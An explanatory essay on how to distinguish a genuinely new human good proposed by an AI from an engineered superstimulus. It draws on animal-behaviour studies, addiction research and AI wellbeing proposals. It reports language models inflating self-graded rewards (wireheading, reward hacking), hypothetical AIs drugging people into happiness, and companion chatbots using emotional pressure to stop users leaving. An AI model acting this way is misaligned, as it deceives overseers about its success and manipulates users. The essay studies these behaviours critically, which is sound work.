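# How to tell a new form of flourishing from an engineered superstimulus

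## The question and the ideas it rests on

An advanced AI system might recommend a way of living or a state of mind that no one has experienced, and describe it as a great good. The system could be right, since people have discovered new goods before. For example, nobody could have asked for a string quartet before composers wrote one. But what the system recommends could also work like slot machines and addictive drugs, by acting on the faculties people use to decide what is good for them. The problem is how to tell these two cases apart.

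A *new good* is a state or way of living that is valuable for people and that no one has yet experienced or conceived. A *false good* is a state that people seek or praise far beyond its worth to them because it affects how they judge. People often overrate holidays and promotions, but experience usually corrects them. With a false good, the experience itself distorts their judgment, so more of it may not help. The *evaluator* is whatever judges a proposal, whether a person, a panel, a questionnaire or a reward signal (the score that a learning system adjusts itself to increase).

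First impressions are poor evidence of whether a new good is real. A real one may seem strange or pointless to people who haven't yet developed the taste or skill it requires, and a false one may seem wonderful because people take it up for its immediate appeal. Trying it also gives limited evidence, since people may praise a false good as highly as a real one.

### Why some people expect unfamiliar goods

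The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the best possible life is far stranger than a tidied-up version of present lives. If it were only that, an AI's claim to have found something beyond it would deserve little attention. Carlsmith sorts visions of utopia into concrete and sublime ones. Concrete utopias are described in specific, human-scale terms, such as shared property or, for one of his friends, a giant pile of pizza and video games all day. Their weakness is that they are too small. Apes deciding whether to become human might have listed unlimited bananas as the main attraction and missed nearly everything that matters about being human. Sublime utopias stress how far the good life lies beyond present understanding, but people have little reason to want a state they can't picture.

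Carlsmith starts from the best moments people have had, notes how they differ from ordinary hours, and supposes that minds could go much further in the same direction. Small changes in brain chemistry already make large differences to how life feels, and a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is nowhere near the physical limits on what a mind could be, so the argument needs no mysticism. Carlsmith allows that it could fail if human values turn out to be too limited for people to care about anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now.

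Carlsmith also expects that anyone who truly experienced a real utopia, however alien, would recognise in it what once moved them in love or joy. Such recognition is a weak test, because an exaggerated copy of a familiar cue is also recognisable, often more so than the original.

The fullest portrait of a sublime utopia is Nick Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), in which a possible future self pleads with a present-day human to bring it into existence. The future self says that the reader's best moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. Reaching Utopia takes three transformations: longer and safer lives, larger minds and higher well-being. The letter argues for unknown goods by analogy with music. Without ears for music, people would not know what they lacked, and they may now lack the sensibility for other things just as valuable. The future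 self can offer only its word as evidence ("All I can give you is my assurance"), but it promises that a one-day visit would make the reader call Utopia home.

Someone promoting a false good could send the same letter. An addict may also say that words can't describe the experience, and a powerful drug might well pass the test of a day's visit. The letter warns that fools will build fools' paradises and tells the reader to change course at signs of harm. This is sound advice, but a dishonest writer could easily include it too, and it relies on the reader's ability to detect harm, which is the kind of ability a false good acts on.

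### Supernormal stimuli, wireheading and the experience machine

A *supernormal stimulus*, or superstimulus, is an exaggerated cue that triggers a stronger response than the natural thing the response evolved for. The biologist Niko Tinbergen, who coined the term, found songbirds that preferred a huge, garish dummy egg to their own eggs. Junk food may affect human appetites in a similar way.

*Wireheading* means driving a reward signal directly, without the events that normally produce it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of pursuing food. In an AI system, wireheading means tampering with the measurement of success instead of achieving it. Africa and Ting treat it as a special case of reward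 hacking, in which a system exploits a badly chosen measure.

Their proof of why an agent would tamper with its reward is short. Suppose that reward cannot exceed 1, that honest work earns at most some amount *r* below 1, and that the agent can always get the full 1 by tampering. Tampering then beats honest work by at least 1 − *r*, however much weight the agent gives to the future. To test whether trained systems behave this way, Africa and Ting let two small language models grade their own answers and, in one condition, used those grades as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. Under outside grading, both were about 0.20. The models inflated their grades far more when summarising, where quality is a matter of judgment, than when labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They also overrated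 their summaries, though by less, when their grades did not count as reward. Results from two small models on three tasks are weak evidence on their own, but the pattern is worrying for anybody who has to judge whole ways of living, where quality is even more ambiguous.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes a related argument. If an agent is given a large reward to signal that the world is in a satisfactory state, it may conclude that its makers were satisfied by sending the reward. No observation can refute that conclusion. An AI that learns from human approval faces a similar ambiguity, because the approval could be a reward for making lives good or for getting people to call them good.

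"Wireheading" is also used for cases in which an AI wireheads people. *What is wireheading* describes thought experiments in which an AI with the goal of making humans happy pumps them full of heroin, and adds that some pure hedonists would not object. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI with the same goal using drugs that flood the brain with dopamine, surgery that fixes faces in a smile, or a virtual world that convinces people their lives are perfect while their bodies waste away.

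The virtual world is close to the *experience machine*, a device imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick that gives its users any experience they like while they float in a tank. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a mistake. The machine differs from a superstimulus in that its users may judge accurately how pleasant the experience is and be wrong only about the world, believing, for example, that there is a novel when there is none.

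### What each theory of well-being would call a false good

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, into three families. Derek Parfit set out this division in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it now standard. Hedonism holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

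A hedonist can object to some engineered superstimuli because people can crave something without enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry discusses a drug imagined by Parfit that causes a strong desire for itself every morning, gives no pleasure, and brings severe suffering if the user goes without. A hedonist would clearly think it a mistake to start taking this drug. A hedonist can also reject a state that is pleasant this month but takes the pleasure out of the following years, or one whose users report more pleasure than they feel.

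The same drug is a problem for the simplest desire theory, which adds up satisfied desires and so counts each morning's dose as a gain. Desire theorists have several ways to fix this. One gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and most people would prefer not to become addicts. Another counts only what a person would want with full information. A third comes from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who distinguishes a mere disposition to act from genuine attraction, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes. On his view, only attraction counts towards well-being, so people gain nothing from satisfying a compulsion that moves them without attracting them.

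Desire theories have a special difficulty with new goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a theory must count only the satisfaction of desires people actually have, so something I would want if I knew more does me no good while I don't want it. On that view, nothing unimagined can benefit anyone until somebody creates the desire for it, which is also how the maker of a false good begins.

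For an objective list theorist, a false good is a state that people love but that provides little of what is on the list, or crowds it out. The theorist can call a state false even when its users enjoy it and would still want it on reflection. A hedonist or a desire theorist may disagree, and evidence about the users will not settle that dispute. But the three agree on a good deal. All of them would condemn a state that people crave without enjoying, wish on reflection that they did not want, and lose their friends to.

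### The two errors

People who accept a false good lose whatever it displaces, which may include health, work and other relationships. They may also lose the ability to notice the loss. Refusing a real good is an error that is harder to notice, because those who would have benefited never learn what they missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from a very early age and now has the chance to work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of either life, though his life might have gone better outside. In Bostrom's letter, the only guilt left in Utopia is knowing that people could have created it sooner.

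A panel that demands stronger evidence will accept fewer false goods but reject more real ones. If *p* is the chance that the good is real, *G* the gain if it is and *L* the loss if it is not, accepting makes sense when *pG* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*. If the possible loss is ten times the possible gain, the panel would need to be about 91 per cent sure that the good is real. The inputs are hard to estimate because the figure for *G* will often come from the AI that made the proposal or from people already in the proposed state.

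Whether people can undo a mistake matters a great deal. People who refuse a proposal can usually reconsider it ten years later. Acceptance may be harder to reverse, because it may change the people who would have to reverse it. This favours caution, but only up to a point, because people who die during the delay lose the good entirely, and a refusal can become a ban that nobody revisits.

### An invented case

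In one invented case, an AI proposes a programme of sound, light and guided attention that gives groups of four people a closeness they say has no name. Of 200 volunteers, 184 call it the best thing in their lives. Daily use rises from one hour to three in two months, and no volunteer asks to stop.

The volunteers may have discovered a new form of friendship, which they would naturally praise, make more time for and want to keep. But the same figures could also describe the early months of an addiction. The other 16 volunteers do not call the programme the best thing in their lives, yet they do not leave either. They may like it moderately, find it hard to stop, or stay because quitting would break up the group for three others. The figures also do not show what the volunteers gave up to spend two extra hours a day on the programme.

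### Flourishing as a target for AI

In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed that AI systems should aim at human flourishing. One proposal, *Positive Alignment*, came from Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and universities. They want AI to actively support flourishing, on terms that users set for themselves, as well as avoid harm. They also hold that individuals routinely misjudge what will make them better off, and that a user may prefer flattery to truth. A false good would bring these commitments into conflict, because users would choose it freely and be wrong. Their most useful suggestion for such a case is to follow people over time and see whether the AI serves as a scaffold for growth or as a crutch. For the closeness programme, that would mean checking whether the volunteers become better friends to people outside their group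 of four.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the problems with present chatbots to training on what users approve of in the moment. They ask companies to offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Their answers would be used first to evaluate the system and, once validated, to train it to favour conversations that people do not come to regret. This should catch flattery, because its comfort often fades. It would be less effective against a false version of the closeness programme, whose users might sincerely report no regret at two months.

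Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose an objective, *R* = *αΠ* + *βF*, where *Π* stands for conventional targets such as profit or engagement, *F* is a flourishing score, and *α* and *β* set their relative weight. As AI makes production abundant, *β* moves towards 1 and flourishing dominates. The score combines physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and many of its indicators are people's own ratings of, for example, belonging and meaning. An AI could therefore raise *F* by improving lives or by improving the ratings. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the framework is not ready to run on its own as a reward function. They pair the ratings with behavioural and administrative records, and call for protection against Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people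 make it a target. They also want safeguards so that gains in one dimension cannot hide serious losses in another. The closeness programme would need such safeguards, because it could raise the emotional, relational and spiritual ratings while health and work decline.

Usage figures can't fill the gap either. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. People's choices are then no longer independent evidence of their welfare. The rise from one hour to three shows that the programme keeps people using it, which it would do whether or not the closeness were real. The 2026 proposals mostly concern familiar goods, such as health and friendship, but a capable system rewarded according to a flourishing score would have no reason to limit its search to states people already know.

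## How an exaggerated signal captures a preference

A superstimulus works because animals respond to cues, and a cue can be present without the thing it usually indicates. In fruit, for example, sweetness goes with ripeness and energy. Animals evolve or learn a preference for sweetness because it leads them to nourishing food. That preference only has to be right for the levels of sweetness they actually encounter, so it may keep getting stronger well beyond that range. When someone makes something sweeter than any fruit, animals prefer it, regardless of its nutritional value.

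The third step matters most. If fruit as sweet as syrup had regularly poisoned human ancestors, people would probably find syrup disgusting. No fruit that sweet grew, so natural selection never corrected a taste for it.

### Eggs and bills

Most of the birds Tinbergen tested, not just the songbirds, preferred exaggerated dummy eggs. His pupil Gerard Baerends studied the effect in much more detail. In the 1950s and 1960s, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he took about two hundred fake eggs, some giant or square, to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. In the main test, he left dummies outside the nest to see which ones a gull would roll back in.

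Baerends and R. H. Drent tested gulls with dummy eggs from half to twice the normal length. According to Delius's 1984 review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, the larger an egg was, the more likely gulls were to retrieve it. They also had a weaker preference for the normal size, which Baerends and Drent attributed to fear of the biggest dummies. Size, shape, colour and speckling each added to an egg's appeal. Gulls clearly preferred a green, densely speckled dummy, 50% larger than normal, to real eggs. Delius thinks gulls can have such broad preferences because they are under no pressure to recognise their own eggs precisely.

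Gull chicks beg by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that newly hatched herring gulls pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands near the tip than at a model of a parent's head, but they did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison in a related species, using incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, 31 chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average and a flat model head 17.1 times. In a second experiment, 22 chicks averaged 20.9 pecks at the rod and 10.4 at the head. In a third, the averages were closer, at 22.0 and 20.1. Those chicks also saw four other models that each had three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suspects that so many attractive objects raised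 their pecking at everything, which would mean that the size of the effect depends on what else the animal has just seen.

Ross-Smith also tested the rod's features one at a time. Adding white stripes to the ordinary model head raised the count by 6.7 pecks, a red bill by 3.6, extra length by 0.6 and thinness by 0.1. Only the gain from the stripes was too large to put down to chance. The four gains add up to 11.0 pecks, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the whole rod and the ordinary head. Someone designing a superstimulus could therefore look for effective features separately and then combine them.

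These gulls have no stripes on their bills, so the rod's stripes, its most effective feature, did not exaggerate anything about a parent. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod looked like a bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith's model of the underside drew only 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary profile. Ross-Smith found some evidence that chicks take the rod for food, since worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed, but could not rule out that the response was an accident of the chicks' nervous systems. In an earlier experiment by Conover and Miller, chicks called to models that resembled a parent's head but pecked at rods in near silence. If they did take the rods for food, chicks may peck in response to either a parent or food, and counting pecks will not distinguish the two.

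The chicks' preference for thin rods also had a limit. Rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick drew about 18.6 pecks, compared with 13.3 for a 1 mm rod and 15.7 for a 12 mm rod, so a response can peak outside the natural range without continuing to rise as the stimulus becomes more extreme.

The textbook result about the red spot needed correcting, because in Tinbergen's original data chicks pecked more at a head with a black patch than at one with a red patch. He attributed this to having shown the red one more often than the others, and later adjusted the figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of his models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, chicks lost interest in it and did not peck at it most. When they showed all the models equally often, the red patch got the most pecks. Tinbergen's explanation was right,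 but he never ran the experiment he later described. Machteld (2013), a former student of Carel ten Cate, writes on a blog that ten Cate noticed the discrepancies after Tinbergen's old data sheets turned up in Leiden.

Within its natural range, the red spot is a useful cue. Ross-Smith cites studies in which its size or colour reflected a gull's diet and condition. But a gull's mate will also respond to a spot that reflects neither. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged one bird's spot in several pairs of yellow-legged gulls, and the partners doubled their effort in feeding the chicks.

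### Beetles on beer bottles

In the best-known case outside the laboratory, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Their 1983 paper, *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to small bumps that reflected light much as the pitted surface of a beetle does. Females are larger than males and cannot fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, so a flying male looks for something big, brown and shiny on the ground.

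To test the attraction, the two men put four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that two of them attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed them. Another male had stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted no beetles. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalls finding the remains of many beetles around the more attractive bottles.

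This was a small test, and Gwynne and Rentz did not vary colour, size and bumps separately, so their account of the cause is a good guess. Gwynne's explanation for why only males make the mistake is that sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male loses little by an occasional bad mating and has little reason to be choosy. But ants can kill a male while he tries to mate with a bottle. More generally, a preference that evolved when mistakes did little harm may be a poor guide once they become dangerous.

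### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer an exaggerated cue. In *peak shift*, an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most strongly to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one does, but by more.

Suppose that a pigeon gets food for pecking a 5 cm square and nothing for pecking a 4 cm square. Both lessons spread to squares of similar size, which psychologists call generalisation. In a simple model, the pigeon's tendency to peck is the pull left by the reward minus the reluctance left by its absence. With invented numbers, the two curves might look like this:

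| Side of square | Pull from reward | Reluctance from no reward | Tendency to peck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 cm | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 cm | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 cm | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 cm | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 cm | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The pigeon pecks most at the 6 cm square, which it has never seen and which has never brought it food, because between 5 and 6 cm the pull falls by only one point while the reluctance falls by three. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers regard peak shift and the inborn kind of superstimulus as essentially the same.

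People may acquire tastes in the same way. Someone who has learned to tell attentive friends from distracted ones might respond most to a degree of attention that no friend has ever given. The preference would be sincere, but it would not come from having experienced such attention.

### Sensory traps

In a *sensory trap*, one animal exploits a response that another evolved for a different purpose. For example, males of one species of water mite tremble their legs in a way that hungry females mistake for prey, which brings the females close enough to court. Females of several fish species prefer red males, even where the males are not naturally red. Ross-Smith argues that this preference carried over from feeding, because red often marks nutritious food.

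A signal that exploits a preference can harm or benefit the animal that responds to it. A cuckoo chick's large, colourful gape and intense calls can lead other birds to feed it at the expense of their own young. Female fiddler crabs, however, benefit from approaching the small hoods or pillars of sand and mud that males build beside their burrows. They approach these structures as they would any object that offers cover. Experiments by the biologist John Christy and colleagues suggest that this response evolved for avoiding predators, because females also approach structures that their own species does not build. The response still helps females find mates more efficiently and with less danger on the way, and a female that ignored such objects would also lose real shelter.

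A signal that starts as a trap can also become more honest over time. In some Mexican fish, males have a yellow band on the tail that looks like an insect larva, and females snap at it. In species with a more conspicuous band, females snap at it less but find it just as attractive in a mate. They seem to have lost most of the feeding response while keeping the attraction. An AI's proposal might likewise appeal to an old response and still benefit the people who accept it, so showing that it appeals to one does not settle whether the proposal is good.

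### From candy bars to AI companions

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to consumer goods in 2007. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers ate. Taste was once a fair guide to what was healthy, but manufacturers learned to make food that tastes good without being healthy. Because buyers can taste sweetness but not healthfulness, competition improves sweetness much more. Yudkowsky thinks game makers face similar pressure, since a video game that is 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. People who know their weaknesses can stay away from the shop or the game, but only if they see the problem coming, which many addicts did not.

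The psychologist Deirdre Barrett extended the argument to much of modern life, including nurturing, romance, territory, defence and entertainment, in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. In an earlier book she described television as exaggerating social cues such as laughter, smiling faces and sudden action.

The evidence is strongest for food. In a 2019 trial led by Kevin Hall at the US National Institutes of Health, 20 adults lived on a research ward and could eat as much as they liked, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed menu and two on a minimally processed one. On the ultra-processed menu, they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained weight. However, the two menus offered similar amounts of sugar, salt and fat. The trial therefore gives more support to Yudkowsky's claim that manufactured food can lead people to overeat than to his explanation of why.

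The evidence for Barrett's wider claims is thinner. In 2006, Marco Costa and Leonardo Corazza compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs and found that artists had enlarged the eyes and lips. This suggests a taste for exaggerated faces but does not show that the taste hurts anyone. Much of the case about television and romance relies on analogy with animals, without measurements like those researchers made of the gulls' responses.

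In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that AI companions, which are chatbots built for lasting emotional relationships, produce unusually strong attachment because they seem to combine the strengths of human partners and pets. Attachment is the system that leads people to seek comfort from someone reliable when they are distressed. Human partners can understand and reassure, but they are not always available and sometimes criticise. Pets are available and don't judge, but they cannot follow a conversation.

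Users of Replika, a companion app, rated themselves closer to their companion than to their friends and colleagues, and only a close family member ranked higher. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet. Users of ChatGPT, a general assistant, ranked it below all their human relationships. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the gulls, which usually preferred the striped rod to the parent's head. AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person helped more, though the pairs had first met briefly face to face. People who keep using a companion app may also have had fewer close relationships to begin with. So far, companions look like an exaggerated signal compared with other technologies, but less clearly so compared with people.

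De Freitas also claims that companion apps exploit the urge to give care as well as the need to receive it. An audit of five major platforms found that all of them used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One chatbot told the user that it existed only for them, and another described grabbing the user's wrist. These tactics kept people engaged longer. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas predicts that the pressure will work best on the most attached users, and that feeling responsible for the chatbot will help explain why some people withdraw from human company. Both predictions still need testing, and trials are only beginning to report on the effects of months of use. In the meantime, De Freitas suggests that auditors ask whether each feature supports users or makes it harder for them to leave.

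### Why a superstimulus can still be good

Music is the best-known objection to a rule that a panel should reject any proposal that exaggerates a natural cue, since such a rule assumes that every superstimulus is worthless. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake". Cheesecake combines the sweetness of fruit with the creaminess of fat in a dose not found in nature, and Pinker thinks music does something similar for faculties that evolved for other purposes, such as language. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has also suggested that music is a superstimulus that acts on people's interest in speech.

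Patrick Savage and colleagues rejected this account of music's origins, arguing in 2021 that human musicality evolved partly because making music together bonds groups. The neuroscientist Aniruddh Patel agrees with Pinker that music is an invention but compares it to the control of fire, another invention that profoundly changed people's lives. Patel's reply is more useful here because it holds even if Pinker is right about the origins. Pinker's claim that music did not evolve to help people survive and reproduce doesn't settle whether it is good for listeners.

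Cooking can also concentrate flavours far beyond those of raw food while making the food safer and easier to digest. A novel may contain more betrayals and reunions than a village sees in a generation, and readers can still understand other people better after reading it. A candy bar and a good stew both exploit a taste for rich food, so the rule would treat them alike.

A strong response can be much weaker evidence that a practice is good outside the range where people's responses were reliable. Suppose that one new practice in five is really good, and that among familiar kinds of practice, eight in ten good ones and one in ten bad ones get rave reviews. A rave review then raises the chance that a practice is good from 20 to 67 per cent. If, outside the reliable range, good practices get rave reviews at the same rate but seven in ten bad ones do too, the same review raises the chance only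 to 22 per cent. An automated search for whatever people praise could make the review even less informative.

The closeness programme probably lies outside the reliable range. Between friends, steady attention and a sense of being understood usually build up over months, and they tend to come with a willingness to help when one of them is ill. The programme may produce the same feelings in an hour a day. The volunteers' praise shows those feelings are strong, but the panel has little reason to think the willingness to help comes with them.

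Researchers could use Ross-Smith's method of testing one feature at a time, running sessions without the lights or the sound, or replacing a volunteer's three usual partners with strangers. If the ratings of closeness hardly changed with strangers, the volunteers would be responding mainly to the programme and not to one another. The experience might still be valuable, as music is, but it would not be the friendship they think it is. The chicks that pecked at rods without calling are a reason to check other behaviour too, such as whether volunteers phone each other, argue and help with house moves, as friends do. Volunteers who praise the closeness but do none of these things outside the sessions may be responding to something other than a friend.

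## When wanting grows faster than enjoyment or benefit

The gulls and beetles made their choices within minutes, but people who take up a new way of living go on choosing it for months. Over that time, how strongly they are drawn to it, which psychologists call *wanting*, can change separately from how much they enjoy it, which they call *liking*. The two usually rise and fall together because people mostly seek what they have enjoyed before. When they diverge, a panel has reason to ask what is driving the seeking.

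### Wanting and liking in the brain

The rat experiments behind the word "wireheading" began in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. Rats with electrodes in certain places, such as the septal area deep in the forebrain, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, but soon gave up once the lever stopped working. Olds came to call these places pleasure centres, but the name was a guess about what the rats felt, because lever pressing shows only that an animal will repeat the action.

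Researchers later made much the same guess about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward pathways. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking from their faces rather than from whether they will work for food. Berridge's team expected drugs that block dopamine to weaken the response to sweetness, but the drugs didn't. The team then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine pathways. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum, a region central to reward, never ate, drank or pursued anything else of their own accord, but they still licked their lips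 as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths.

The licking was more than a fixed reflex. Rats without dopamine could still learn to gape in disgust at a sweet taste they had once liked, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their liking for another taste. Stimulating the dopamine system, rather than destroying it, made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their liking for it. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards in general.

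Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction separates wanting a drug from liking it. In vulnerable people, repeated and intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to anything associated with the drug, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls. The change can last for months or years. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and why some crave a drug they no longer expect to enjoy. Many users never reach this stage. Of those who try heroin, for example, only 25 to 40 per cent become addicted.

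According to an older theory, addicts keep taking a drug mainly to escape the distress of being without it. Robinson and Berridge accept that this is true of many addicts, but point out that cocaine is highly addictive and causes only weak withdrawal. On both theories, people can try harder to get a drug while enjoying it less, so a panel doesn't have to settle this dispute.

Wanting is harder to measure, because people can be wrong about what they want. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they had tried each equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a dose of morphine they believed was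 a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

People can also fail to notice ordinary desires. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes a study in which thirsty people were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, while those shown angry faces poured and drank less and would pay less. Neither group reported a change in mood. Berridge adds that people explaining their choices may construct a plausible story instead of observing the cause. So a panel should count what people do to get a state as well as ask how much they want it.

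In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on two patients who controlled electrodes in their own brains. They stimulated some sites at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One kept pressing the button because the current brought him close to a memory that he could never quite recall. If Heath had only counted presses, he might have concluded that the man enjoyed this site most.

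In a later case, the patient did feel pleasure. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a woman of 48 with an electrode in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She stimulated herself compulsively, which produced erotic sensations. The current also weakened the left side of her body, dulled its sense of touch and impaired her verbal abilities. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. A panel that asked her only about pleasure would have missed these problems. The three patients were all ill beforehand, and their cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

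### Deriving the test

These cases suggest that a panel should track at least three things for each person over time: how hard they seek the state, how much they enjoy it, and how well the rest of their life is going. If wanting rises while enjoyment or benefit stays flat or falls, the panel should suspect a false good.

When people come to want something more strongly, it is normally because they enjoy it more or because it does them more good. If neither has grown, something else has strengthened the desire. The cause may be a sensitised response to cues, as in Robinson and Berridge's theory, or dread of going without.

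Wanting can also grow faster than enjoyment or benefit for innocent reasons. People want a friend's company more in the week before the friend moves abroad, although the friend is no better company than before. A runner in the third month of marathon training may enjoy the runs less and still want to do more of them, but a record of the runner's fitness would show the benefit. Evidence of a false good is strongest when both enjoyment and benefit fall, and weakest when enjoyment rises and only the benefit is flat, as with many hobbies. A hedonist would say that in those cases the enjoyment is the benefit.

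### A month with a chatbot that seeks friendship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt so far to measure wanting, enjoyment and benefit in people using an AI. In one study, 2,028 British adults, representative of the census in age, sex and race, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

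Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, known as a steering vector, to its internal activity. The five settings ran from −1, which made the chatbot cold and formal, to +1, which made it joke, profess feelings, confide in the user and claim to have lived through things. Unlike with written instructions, users could not talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

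Liking changed first. After the opening session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from ratings of the warm versions, which fell by 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points over the month. The rest came from ratings of the cold versions, which rose by slightly more. People did not find the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones at any stage.

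Wanting, by contrast, rose. Each week participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with warmer versions, though that difference was only just statistically significant. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. By the end, users of the warm versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

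To check these reports against behaviour, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would soon shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44 per cent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap. Within the month-long study, they did randomly assign people to versions of the chatbot, and those given the warm versions, taken together, were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those given the cold ones.

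Fading pleasure and deepening attachment need not be a bad sign, since people often lose the first excitement of a friendship or a marriage and still grow more attached. Kirk and colleagues reply that in healthy relationships something else grows in place of the novelty. Their participants felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it as the weeks passed, and these feelings declined faster with warmer versions.

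People's health did not improve either. Right after a conversation, the warm versions lifted mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this effect shrank over the month. After four weeks, the difference between warm and cold on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general well-being was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. On loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. People who discussed their emotions ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no better or worse off than people who had a single session, while the policy group was slightly better off, but people were again not randomly assigned in the comparison with the single-session group.

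Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants according to whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

In the month-long study, the 23 per cent of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell were classed as showing signs of dependency. The figure needs careful reading because it covers all participants, including those who spent the month discussing policy with a cold and formal chatbot. Wanting was measured by one survey question about sadness, which is very different from counting how often somebody presses a button. Only the direction of change counts, so a small rise in sadness and a small drop in liking are enough.

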